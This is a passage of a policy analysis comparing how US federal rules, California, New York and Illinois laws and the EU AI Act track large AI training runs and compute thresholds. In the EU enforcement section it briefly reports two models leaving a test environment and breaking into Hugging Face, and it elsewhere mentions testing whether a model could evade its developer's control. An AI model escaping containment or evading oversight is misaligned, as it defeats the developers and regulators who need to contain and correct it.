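The two duties could have been a partial check on each other. If a cloud company reported a cluster and no developer reported a run, the Bureau could have asked the cloud company what the machines had been doing. The check would have failed if one company owned the cluster, trained the model and reported neither. It would also have failed for a cluster of 30,000 H100s, which was below the cluster threshold but could complete a reportable run in about 98 days.

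A developer could also lawfully avoid reporting by staying below the thresholds. Morrison Foerster expected the order to encourage some companies to build models and clusters just below them, and compared this with Nvidia designing chips to fall just below US export limits. The choice of 10^26 as a threshold was disputed from the beginning, and the economist Samuel Hammond pointed out that a model below it could still be dangerous.

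### Could the President demand these reports?

An executive order normally directs government officials. It can bind private companies only if the Constitution or Congress has given the President that power. President Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, which lets the President direct private industry for national defence.

The law firm Morrison Foerster questioned whether the Act reached this far. The Act's main powers depend on its definition of national defence, which covers military and energy production, homeland security, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness. A general-purpose language model, sold mostly to offices and ordinary users, does not obviously fit that definition. The firm expected the question to attract attention but did not answer it.

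In the proposed rule, the Commerce Department argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already use AI models to improve their equipment, and that more capable models would make it more effective. The department said the government therefore needed to know how many US companies were developing such models, how reliable the models were, and how well their developers protected them against attack. It said the government also had to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons. This reasoning explains why a measure that the White House had presented as a safety rule appeared among the government's surveys of the defence industry.

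Another provision of the Act, which fits better than its general definition, lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what US industry can supply for national defence. LawAI, a research institute on AI and law, distinguishes this power, in Title VII, from the power in Title I to compel companies. Biden used only the Title VII power, and requiring a company to answer questions is less intrusive than telling it what to make or whom to supply.

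Supporters could also point to precedent. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) describes the Act as routinely used by presidents, including Donald Trump, who used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to control exports of medical goods and increase the production of supplies. Trump's use concerned goods rather than reports, so the Bureau's own long series of industry surveys is a better precedent. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, cited those surveys in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

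The legal case for the survey looks fairly strong. The case for the permanent rule was weaker, because a quarterly reporting duty with no end date, covering matters such as a model's ability to copy itself, looks more like supervision than a study of industrial capacity. A future government that wants a lasting registry of training runs would face less legal risk with a statute written for that purpose.

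### How much of a burden?

The Bureau estimated that the rule would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's working time. Even at $200 an hour, each company would spend less than $70,000. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for one run at the threshold would cost at least $70 million, assuming an optimistic hourly price. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours, which is still a small amount of work for a company that can afford such a run.

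The risk of exposing their plans is a bigger drawback for developers than the working hours that reporting takes. Companies competing to release the best model don't want anyone to know when they will start training the next one, or at what scale. The Bureau called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A single government office holding every leading company's plans and security arrangements would be an attractive target for foreign spies. Keeping the reports confidential partly addresses this concern, but it also excludes outsiders who might notice a missing entry.

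Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, called the requirement proportionate because companies were spending billions on training while their own chief executives warned of superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, considered it an important step but far from enough. Both comments appear in the report on Raimondo's announcement. President Trump, in a later order, described his predecessor's AI policies as bureaucratic constraints on developers and credited their removal with growth in the industry.

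### The revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which also cancelled many other earlier orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the date. The reporting duty had lasted 360 days, counted from the date of the survey.

The revocation removed the order that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. Proposed rules are not binding, so no company ever owed a quarterly notice under it. The draft also cited as authority the Defense Production Act itself and a 2012 order that delegated the Act's powers to government departments. A later president could therefore try to revive the reports without a new AI law if the Act is in force. Congress has to renew the Act periodically, and according to LawAI, its most recent extension ends in September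 2026.

In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, the first model estimated to exceed the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. If its training took the usual two to six months, much of the run fell within the last months of the order. Any report xAI made would be confidential, so the public can't tell whether the company reported the run.

### A voluntary framework

Federal interest in unreleased models returned in 2026, after new models became very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their most capable models before release.

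The framework depends on a classified test of a model's abilities in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, the US agency for electronic intelligence, decides which results make a model a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The President withdrew that draft on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hold US companies back in competing with China.

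The order doesn't require developers to report training runs. It has no compute threshold and no duty to declare clusters, and it rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It also applies much later in a model's development than the old duty did, because officials can't measure a model's skill at hacking until there is a model to test, whereas a company can report a planned run of 10^26 operations months in advance. The 30-day period is counted back from a planned release, so a company that keeps a model for internal use has no release date to count from.

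A developer can also decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers do so or if the agencies define covered models too narrowly. Arnold & Porter point out that the order mentions no consequences for refusing, which could leave agencies room to create incentives. The administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. That may have put pressure on companies to volunteer, though such pressure works only on developers the government already knows about.

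The public has had trouble finding out what the framework contains. An official said that the agencies had completed it by 1 August 2026. On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked the Commerce Department for the full text in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). Under the 2023 order, only the companies' reports were secret. The thresholds and questions were public, so a company or journalist could work out who ought to have reported. Outsiders can't work this out now, because the test is classified and the framework is unpublished.

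### Bills in Congress

A new statute could restore a duty to report without relying on a law from the Korean War. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as part of a larger draft the two had published earlier, the Great American AI Act. The bill was still before House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

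The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, uses the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. A "frontier developer" is anyone operating in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started to train, a model that meets this threshold. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which the bill defines as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

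| Duty | Who | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large developers | Yearly, and after major changes | Names, addresses, owners, contacts |
| Report on a model | All frontier developers | At or before deployment | Release date, intended use, risk assessments |
| Summary of internal-use risks | Large developers | Every three months, or as agreed | Assessment of catastrophic risks |
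| Audit by an outside firm | Large developers | Yearly | Whether the company follows its own safety framework |
| Assessment by a licensed body | Very large developers | At least every six months | Whether its safety measures are adequate |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | Stolen weights, loss of control and similar events |

None of these requires developers to report a training run. The disclosure statement comes closest in form. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without one, and the Commerce Department would publish a list of the companies that had filed. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day. But the list would register only companies, so a developer's entry would look the same whether it trained one frontier model in a year or ten.

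A newly qualifying developer would also have at least 90 days to file. A rich company that had never trained a frontier model would usually qualify when it started training its first, and with a cluster at the old reporting threshold it could finish about two months before its statement was due. A company that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would not count as large, because the bill requires both the spending and the revenue. A developer working in secret with no product to sell might well be in that position.

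The summaries of internal-use risks go further than anything in the 2023 order in one respect, since they continue after training and cover models the public has never seen. They must describe catastrophic risks, meaning material risks that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An official could learn from a summary that an unreleased model exists, but the bill does not require the company to list its models or runs, and a run still in progress may not count as internal use.

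Outside auditors would have a better chance of finding an omitted model. They would have access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, and the safety framework they check must apply to all of the company's frontier models. An auditor who found a model missing from the company's paperwork would have independent evidence, as ethics committee files provided in medicine. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and a developer that had never identified itself would not have one.

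The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million for each day of violation. That power is much stronger than any in Executive Order 14110, which would have told officials of a planned run but gave them no special power to stop it. However, the bill does not require notice of planned runs, so the Secretary could use the power only against a model that officials knew about.

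The Congressional Research Service mentions other federal proposals that would apply at an even later stage of a model's development. It describes the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, H.R. 6356, as requiring evaluation of certain models before deployment, by which time training is over.

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, states would also have difficulty filling the gap. Section 9 would stop them from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new obligations on developers to disclose information about a model's training, where the disclosure relates to catastrophic risk. A state registry of large training runs would probably be banned. Until such a law passes, states can set their own requirements, and several have.

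## What do the state laws and the EU AI Act put on record about a training run?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, and the European Union regulates such models under its AI Act. The state laws mostly produce documents about models already on the market and lists of companies. Only the EU law requires developers to give notice when a particular model reaches a set amount of compute, and they may not have to do so for a model they never release.

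### California: a developer from the first day

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law uses the same threshold as the 2023 federal order, 10^26 operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute. A company therefore becomes a frontier developer on the first day of a large run, when almost all of the computation remains to be done.

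The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change to the model. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the law covers the model. The developer was a frontier developer from the first day if it had already planned both stages, but became one months later if it decided on the reinforcement learning only after pre-training. An outsider would have trouble telling which happened.

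This early status brings few duties at first. The company does not have to tell California that it has started a run or become a frontier developer, and SB 53 does not create a list of such companies. The company does not have to publish anything about a particular model until it deploys the model, which means making it available to outsiders for use, modification or copying. Using the model internally or giving it to an outside tester does not count as deployment.

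At deployment, the developer must publish a transparency report on its website. The report gives the release date, intended uses, languages, types of output, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers (those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year) must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require the report to include the amount of training compute, the dates of the run or the hardware. A developer can also use a system card as the report. Many companies already publish system cards with new models, so a reader can't infer from the report alone that a model exceeded the threshold.

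Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. One framework covers all of a company's frontier models and does not have to name any of them.

### The confidential summaries

California officials might still learn of an unreleased model from a developer's risk summaries. Every three months, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. The developer can set a different reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

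Suppose a company finishes training a model in March and lets its engineers use it to write code. In May it tests whether the model could evade the company's control, and in June it summarises the results for the office. An official who reads the summary would probably learn that the model exists. But the law doesn't require the company to name the model, state how much compute it used or say when training began.

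A run still in progress may produce no summary, because nobody is using the model yet. A company that has made no assessment also has nothing to summarise. A large developer would find it hard to justify having no assessment, because its published framework must cover the risks of internal use and the law requires it to follow that framework.

The public will not see these summaries. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and California's public records law does not apply to the summaries. From January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report of anonymised totals, but the report covers safety incidents and not internal use, so it will not show how many companies sent summaries.

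Smaller frontier developers do not have to send summaries. A start-up with billions from investors and little revenue could train a frontier model and use it internally without sending the state regular reports. It would still have to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it and say whether the incident involved internal use. But the definition of such incidents is narrow, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury.

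Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. But a small developer could train a model in secret, use it for a year and then release it with the required report without breaking SB 53's disclosure rules.

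### New York's list of companies

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Legislators then amended it to resemble California's law more closely. According to Morrison Foerster, the amendments replaced a compute-based test with the $500 million revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Enforcement starts in January 2027.

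New York will require a similar report at deployment and a similar confidential summary every three months, which companies will send to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and exempts accredited universities doing academic research.

New York also goes further than California by requiring large developers to register. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement. Because the rule covers development, a company already on file would have registered before its next training run, as researchers do before clinical trials, but the information it has to register is different.

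The statement must identify:

- the company and every name under which it does business
- its main address and its offices in New York
- its significant owners, including, for a private company, anyone who held 5% or more in the past five years
- three people whom officials can contact

None of these items concerns training, and the section requires more detail about former shareholders than about models. The office must publish a list of filing companies without their contact details, so the public will see which companies filed but not their training runs.

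A company renews its statement every two years, or earlier if a model changes owner or the information materially changes. Starting a training run doesn't change any of the listed information. A cluster at the old federal threshold could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so a company with one such cluster could complete 25 runs between renewals. Its public entry would be the same as that of a company that trained only one model.

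The list may still expose an unregistered company. From 2027, anyone can check it for a firm known to sell a frontier model in New York and to have revenue well above $500 million. A missing name would prove very little about a less visible company, which might have too little revenue, do no relevant business in New York, or have trained no frontier model. Outsiders often can't check a private company's revenue.

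After notice and a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a company that fails to file, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, or about 0.5% of Heim and Koessler's $70 million estimate for a run at the threshold. The attorney general's larger penalties cover failures such as missing reports and false statements. A large company would probably file anyway, since the form is short and a public omission would be embarrassing.

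New York officials could try to add questions about planned runs, estimated compute or unreleased models to the form without a new statute. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and Morrison Foerster note that the office may add reporting or publication requirements to further safety and transparency. A developer might object in court that the legislature meant to register companies, but the section's wording gives the office a reasonable argument.

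### Illinois and the outside auditor

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315. The act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same revenue test of $500 million. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must keep a disclosure statement on file with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and renew it every year.

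Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists the statement's contents as the company's identity, its Illinois locations, certain owners and its contacts for regulators. As in New York, the contents do not include training. The penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day. Illinois's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the other main duties and up to $3 million for each later one.

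The main addition in the Illinois law is an audit. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The audit covers the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls, and the auditor must explain each departure from the rules.

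Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the agency and the attorney general. It must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. An official investigating a hidden model years later could then compare the company's account with the report.

The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act. The Act doesn't require companies to list their training runs, so an unlisted run is not a violation. The auditor could report it only if the company had also broken a rule, for example by ignoring its own framework when it started using the model.

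Other legislators considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reports that SB 53 gained an audit clause in July 2025 but that the final text left it out. New York's bill originally had one too, but lost it after fierce opposition. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power, whose records could have provided evidence of a run from someone other than the developer. None of the three laws now in place includes such duties.

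### The EU's two weeks

The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and counts as a model with systemic risk. Its provider (the Act's term for a developer that places a model on the market) then has extra duties on testing, security and incident reporting.

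The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay" and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include information showing that the condition has been or will be met, usually an estimate of training compute. None of the three state laws explicitly requires that estimate.

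The two starting points for the deadline can produce quite different dates. Take a run of 10^26 operations on a cluster that performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, the example used earlier for the federal rule:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

A developer knows the final configuration, and has committed its chips, up to two weeks before training starts. If the EU deadline runs from then, the notice is due around the start of training, so the rule can come close to prospective registration, with a short grace period like the one in the US law on clinical trials. A deadline that ran from the moment the model crossed the threshold would instead fall on the 17th day of a 29-day run.

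When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. This list would be the closest thing in the four laws to a public registry of models. It would omit training dates and scale unless the Commission chose to add them, and confidentiality might keep an unreleased model off the list.

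If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risks that nobody has notified, Article 52 also lets it designate the model itself. An independent scientific panel can prompt it to do so with a formal alert. In February 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that, according to an internal document, the Commission had given low priority to further rules on the criteria for designation. The Commission can designate a model without those rules, but it still has to hear about the model from someone.

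### Does the duty reach a model nobody sells?

The Act's definitions make this uncertain. Under the annotated text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a general-purpose AI model does not include one used for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market. A provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market or puts a system into service. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes from these definitions that the duties seem to depend on market release, which leaves a gap because some of the most serious recent incidents involved models still in internal testing.

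The notification clause, however, makes more sense if a developer planning to sell a model in Europe must give notice before or during training. A duty to report that a model *will* meet the threshold would have little purpose if it began only at release, when training is usually over. A developer that intends only internal use has a much stronger argument that it need not notify. It could also decide to sell the model later and claim that it had no such plan during training, and the Commission would need the company's internal documents to prove otherwise.

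### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained enforcement powers. The office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

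Fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. That is about 800 times New York's fine for a statement that is missing for a full year, if a euro is counted as equal to a dollar.

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". On 24 August it took the more formal step of sending model providers its first requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They reportedly focused on systemic risk. The Commission has not published the full list of recipients.

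A false or missing answer to such a request can lead to a fine. The AI Office could therefore ask a provider about its unreleased models, though the provider might reply that those models fall outside the Act. As with the US survey of January 2024, the Office can write only to companies it has already identified.

People outside a provider's management can also give the AI Office information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers, a complaint form for anyone, and a separate channel for businesses that build on another company's model. The scientific panel of 60 independent experts had recently held its first meeting.

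These arrangements were still new in July 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from "a company blog post". His complaint was about an incident, which is harder to keep quiet than a training run that goes smoothly.

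### The four laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Starting to train a model intended to exceed 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York | Frontier model above 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million in revenue | General-purpose model that exceeds 10^25 operations, or will |
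| Moment of reporting | At deployment; every three months on internal use (large developers) | Same, plus a company statement every two years | At deployment; company statement every year; audit every year from 2028 | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing it will be reached |
| Recipient | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; state emergency agency; attorney general | European Commission |
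| What the public sees | Safety frameworks; reports on released models | Same, plus a list of companies | Safety frameworks; reports on released models; redacted audits | A list of models with systemic risk, as the Act requires |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1,000 a day for a missing statement; $1 million, then $3 million, for other failures | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
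| Current state | In force | Enforcement from January 2027 | In force from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Enforcement since August 2026 |

This hypothetical example applies all four laws to one training run. A large company files its statements in New York and Illinois in January 2027. On 1 February it starts a 29-day run of 10^26 operations on a cluster in New York. It uses the finished model for its own research from March and releases it on 1 September.

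On 1 February, when training begins, none of the three states receives anything. California and New York may learn of the model from the summaries due in spring and summer, if the company has assessed the risks of using it and describes it clearly enough. The first required public record appears on 1 September, 212 days after training began, and gives the release date but not the training date. An Illinois auditor might come across the run in 2028.

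If the company planned from the start to sell the model in Europe and followed the stricter reading of Article 52, it would notify the Commission by mid-February at the latest. If the company never released the model anywhere, the states would publish nothing about it, and the Commission might not be entitled to a notice.

### Trust first, verify later?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in November 2025 that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, and probably to catch only egregious cases. The group wanted outside audits, which Illinois adopted the following summer. It also objected that a company could publish a framework promising almost nothing and still comply.

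Its criticism was mainly about whether companies keep their safety promises, but it applies even more strongly to undisclosed runs. An attorney general who doubts a published risk assessment can read it and ask for the evidence behind it, but has no document to examine when nobody has mentioned the run. Direct questions may not help much either, judging by the wrong answers *The BMJ* received about late-registered trials.

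Defenders of SB 53 see it as a first step. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, called it a blueprint for transparency that generates evidence. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, says the law can build knowledge for later regulation without halting the development of a technology that many people consider economically and scientifically important.

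*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest defence of SB 53's approach. It argues that governments that act too early may lock in poor rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 tries to reduce both risks. It lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives officials some power to check that evidence. The report adds that New York and Illinois have already copied much of this approach.

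The Carnegie report recommends that California build on the law by strengthening its capacity to evaluate models, making sure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research. The last recommendation concerns internal use, where a developer might gain a large advantage from a model before releasing it. One of the report's authors now works at the California office that receives the companies' summaries, and another works at Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers.

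This is a persuasive defence of learning about risk. Before SB 53, companies chose whether to publish a framework, and a state could not hold them to it so easily. But the argument depends on developers making statements that someone can later check, and no state law requires them to state that a run has begun. Without the company's cooperation, evidence of such a run can reach officials mainly through whistleblowers, whom California and Illinois protect but the RAISE Act does not.

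A state could keep its trust in companies' safety practices and still require the confidential summaries to include each large run's start date and estimated compute. Officials would then have specific claims to verify. The burden would be small because developers make these estimates anyway, but companies would reasonably worry about leaks of their plans.

### Will Washington override the states?

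Any such addition depends on states keeping the power to regulate frontier developers. Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to remove that power through preemption, by which federal law can displace state law. Supporters want one national standard instead of different rules in each state. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December, supporters hoped to use a must-pass defence bill, but the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said it "wasn't the best place" for the measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

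President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that federal rules could implicitly override a law such as Colorado's AI Act.

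None of these measures is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the President nor the FTC can cancel a state law on its own authority. Courts had not settled the dispute by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado rewrote its law before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI, so the pressure had some effect.

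A federal statute would have a firmer legal basis. In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper concluded in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. On 16 June, 203 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, urged Congress to remove the override (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026).

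Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of its sweeping override. The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, has a narrower override, but it would still block new state obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the act targets. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

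On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline of the proposal that is more favourable to the states. It calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. This version may not become law either. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and Axios expected in June that a Democratic majority would probably prefer the party's own framework to Trahan's bipartisan deal. For now, no federal statute overrides the three state laws.

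The bill as introduced would probably ban a state registry of training runs. Under a federal floor, a state rule requiring developers to report each large run could survive as more protective, because the bill itself registers only companies. A developer could argue that reporting a run adds paperwork without protecting anyone, and the outline doesn't say who would decide whether it does.

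## Does a compute threshold still pick out the runs that matter?

A developer usually doesn't have to report a run below the compute threshold, which is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in the three state laws. Clinical trials have less of this problem because the medical journals' rule has no minimum size. A trial with 20 participants must be registered, just like one with 20,000.

### The argument in 2024

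Heim and Koessler made the main case for thresholds in 2024, noting that developers can estimate compute early and that it rises with cost. They also argued that compute is hard to game, because a developer who cuts it to avoid a duty generally gets a weaker model, which poses less risk. And they thought outsiders such as cloud companies could check the figure without learning how the model works.

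Some proponents of compute thresholds wanted regulators to use them to identify models that might cause large-scale harm, and to make companies invest properly in understanding the risks. The safeguards a model needed would depend on later tests. If a precaution applied because of compute alone, the developer should be able to drop it once tests showed it was unnecessary.

Hooker (2024) questioned whether compute tracks risk at all and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism oversimplified the purpose of thresholds and misdescribed the laws that used them. They were largely right about the laws, since the 2023 order and the EU's AI Act mostly used compute to trigger notices and tests. But obsolescence is a problem even for a first filter, because if a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody is obliged to carry out the more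 careful tests that were supposed to follow.

Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Since then, better algorithms, abilities added after pre-training, and small models trained using large ones have tended to weaken it.

### The same ability for less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, for example through better model designs and cleaner data. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. After two years, a developer could match a model that had needed 10^26 operations with:

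10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

*California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency doubles one and a half times in two years, which gives about 3.5 × 10^25.

| Rate of improvement | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
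| Doubling every 16 months | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.4 years |

The US threshold of 10^26 operations dates from October 2023, so the three-year column describes autumn 2026. An ability that would have required a run at the threshold in 2023 now takes less than a twentieth of that compute at the faster rate, and about a fifth at the slower rate.

Both rates are averages, and individual models can differ a lot from them. When Epoch AI tested a method for estimating compute from benchmark scores, it estimated 4.6 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 1.0 × 10^24. The model scored like one trained with more than four times as much compute. Part of that gap may be error in the method, but the whole gap equals more than a year of progress at the threefold rate.

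Whether this makes the threshold too high depends on what the law is meant to catch. If the law targets an ability that is dangerous in itself, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as less compute is needed to train a model with that ability. If it targets the most capable models of the day, the threshold should rise. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. If that continued for three years, the largest runs would be 64 times bigger, and a fixed threshold would cover many models well behind the frontier, though it could still miss smaller models with the dangerous ability.

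### Ability added after pre-training

Developers can improve a finished model with relatively little compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would. A model pre-trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4 × 10^26, even though the compute counted for legal purposes had risen by only a few per cent.

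The state laws and the European Commission count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the compute threshold, but this helps only when an improvement takes a lot of compute, and some of the most useful changes take little.

Training totals exclude the computation a model performs when someone uses it. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they write more. At 2 operations per active weight for each token, a model with 40 billion active weights needs about 8 × 10^13 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 8 × 10^15 for one of 100,000. The longer answer may be much better, even though the model's training compute is the same.

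Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that almost every frontier AI law then in force or in draft would be undermined if progress stopped depending on larger pre-training runs. In January 2025, he cited reports that leading companies were disappointed with their latest large runs and might be running out of good training text. Regulators could follow a few rich companies because only those could afford the next step up in scale. If progress came from other sources, he expected more companies to reach the frontier, by routes that were harder to predict.

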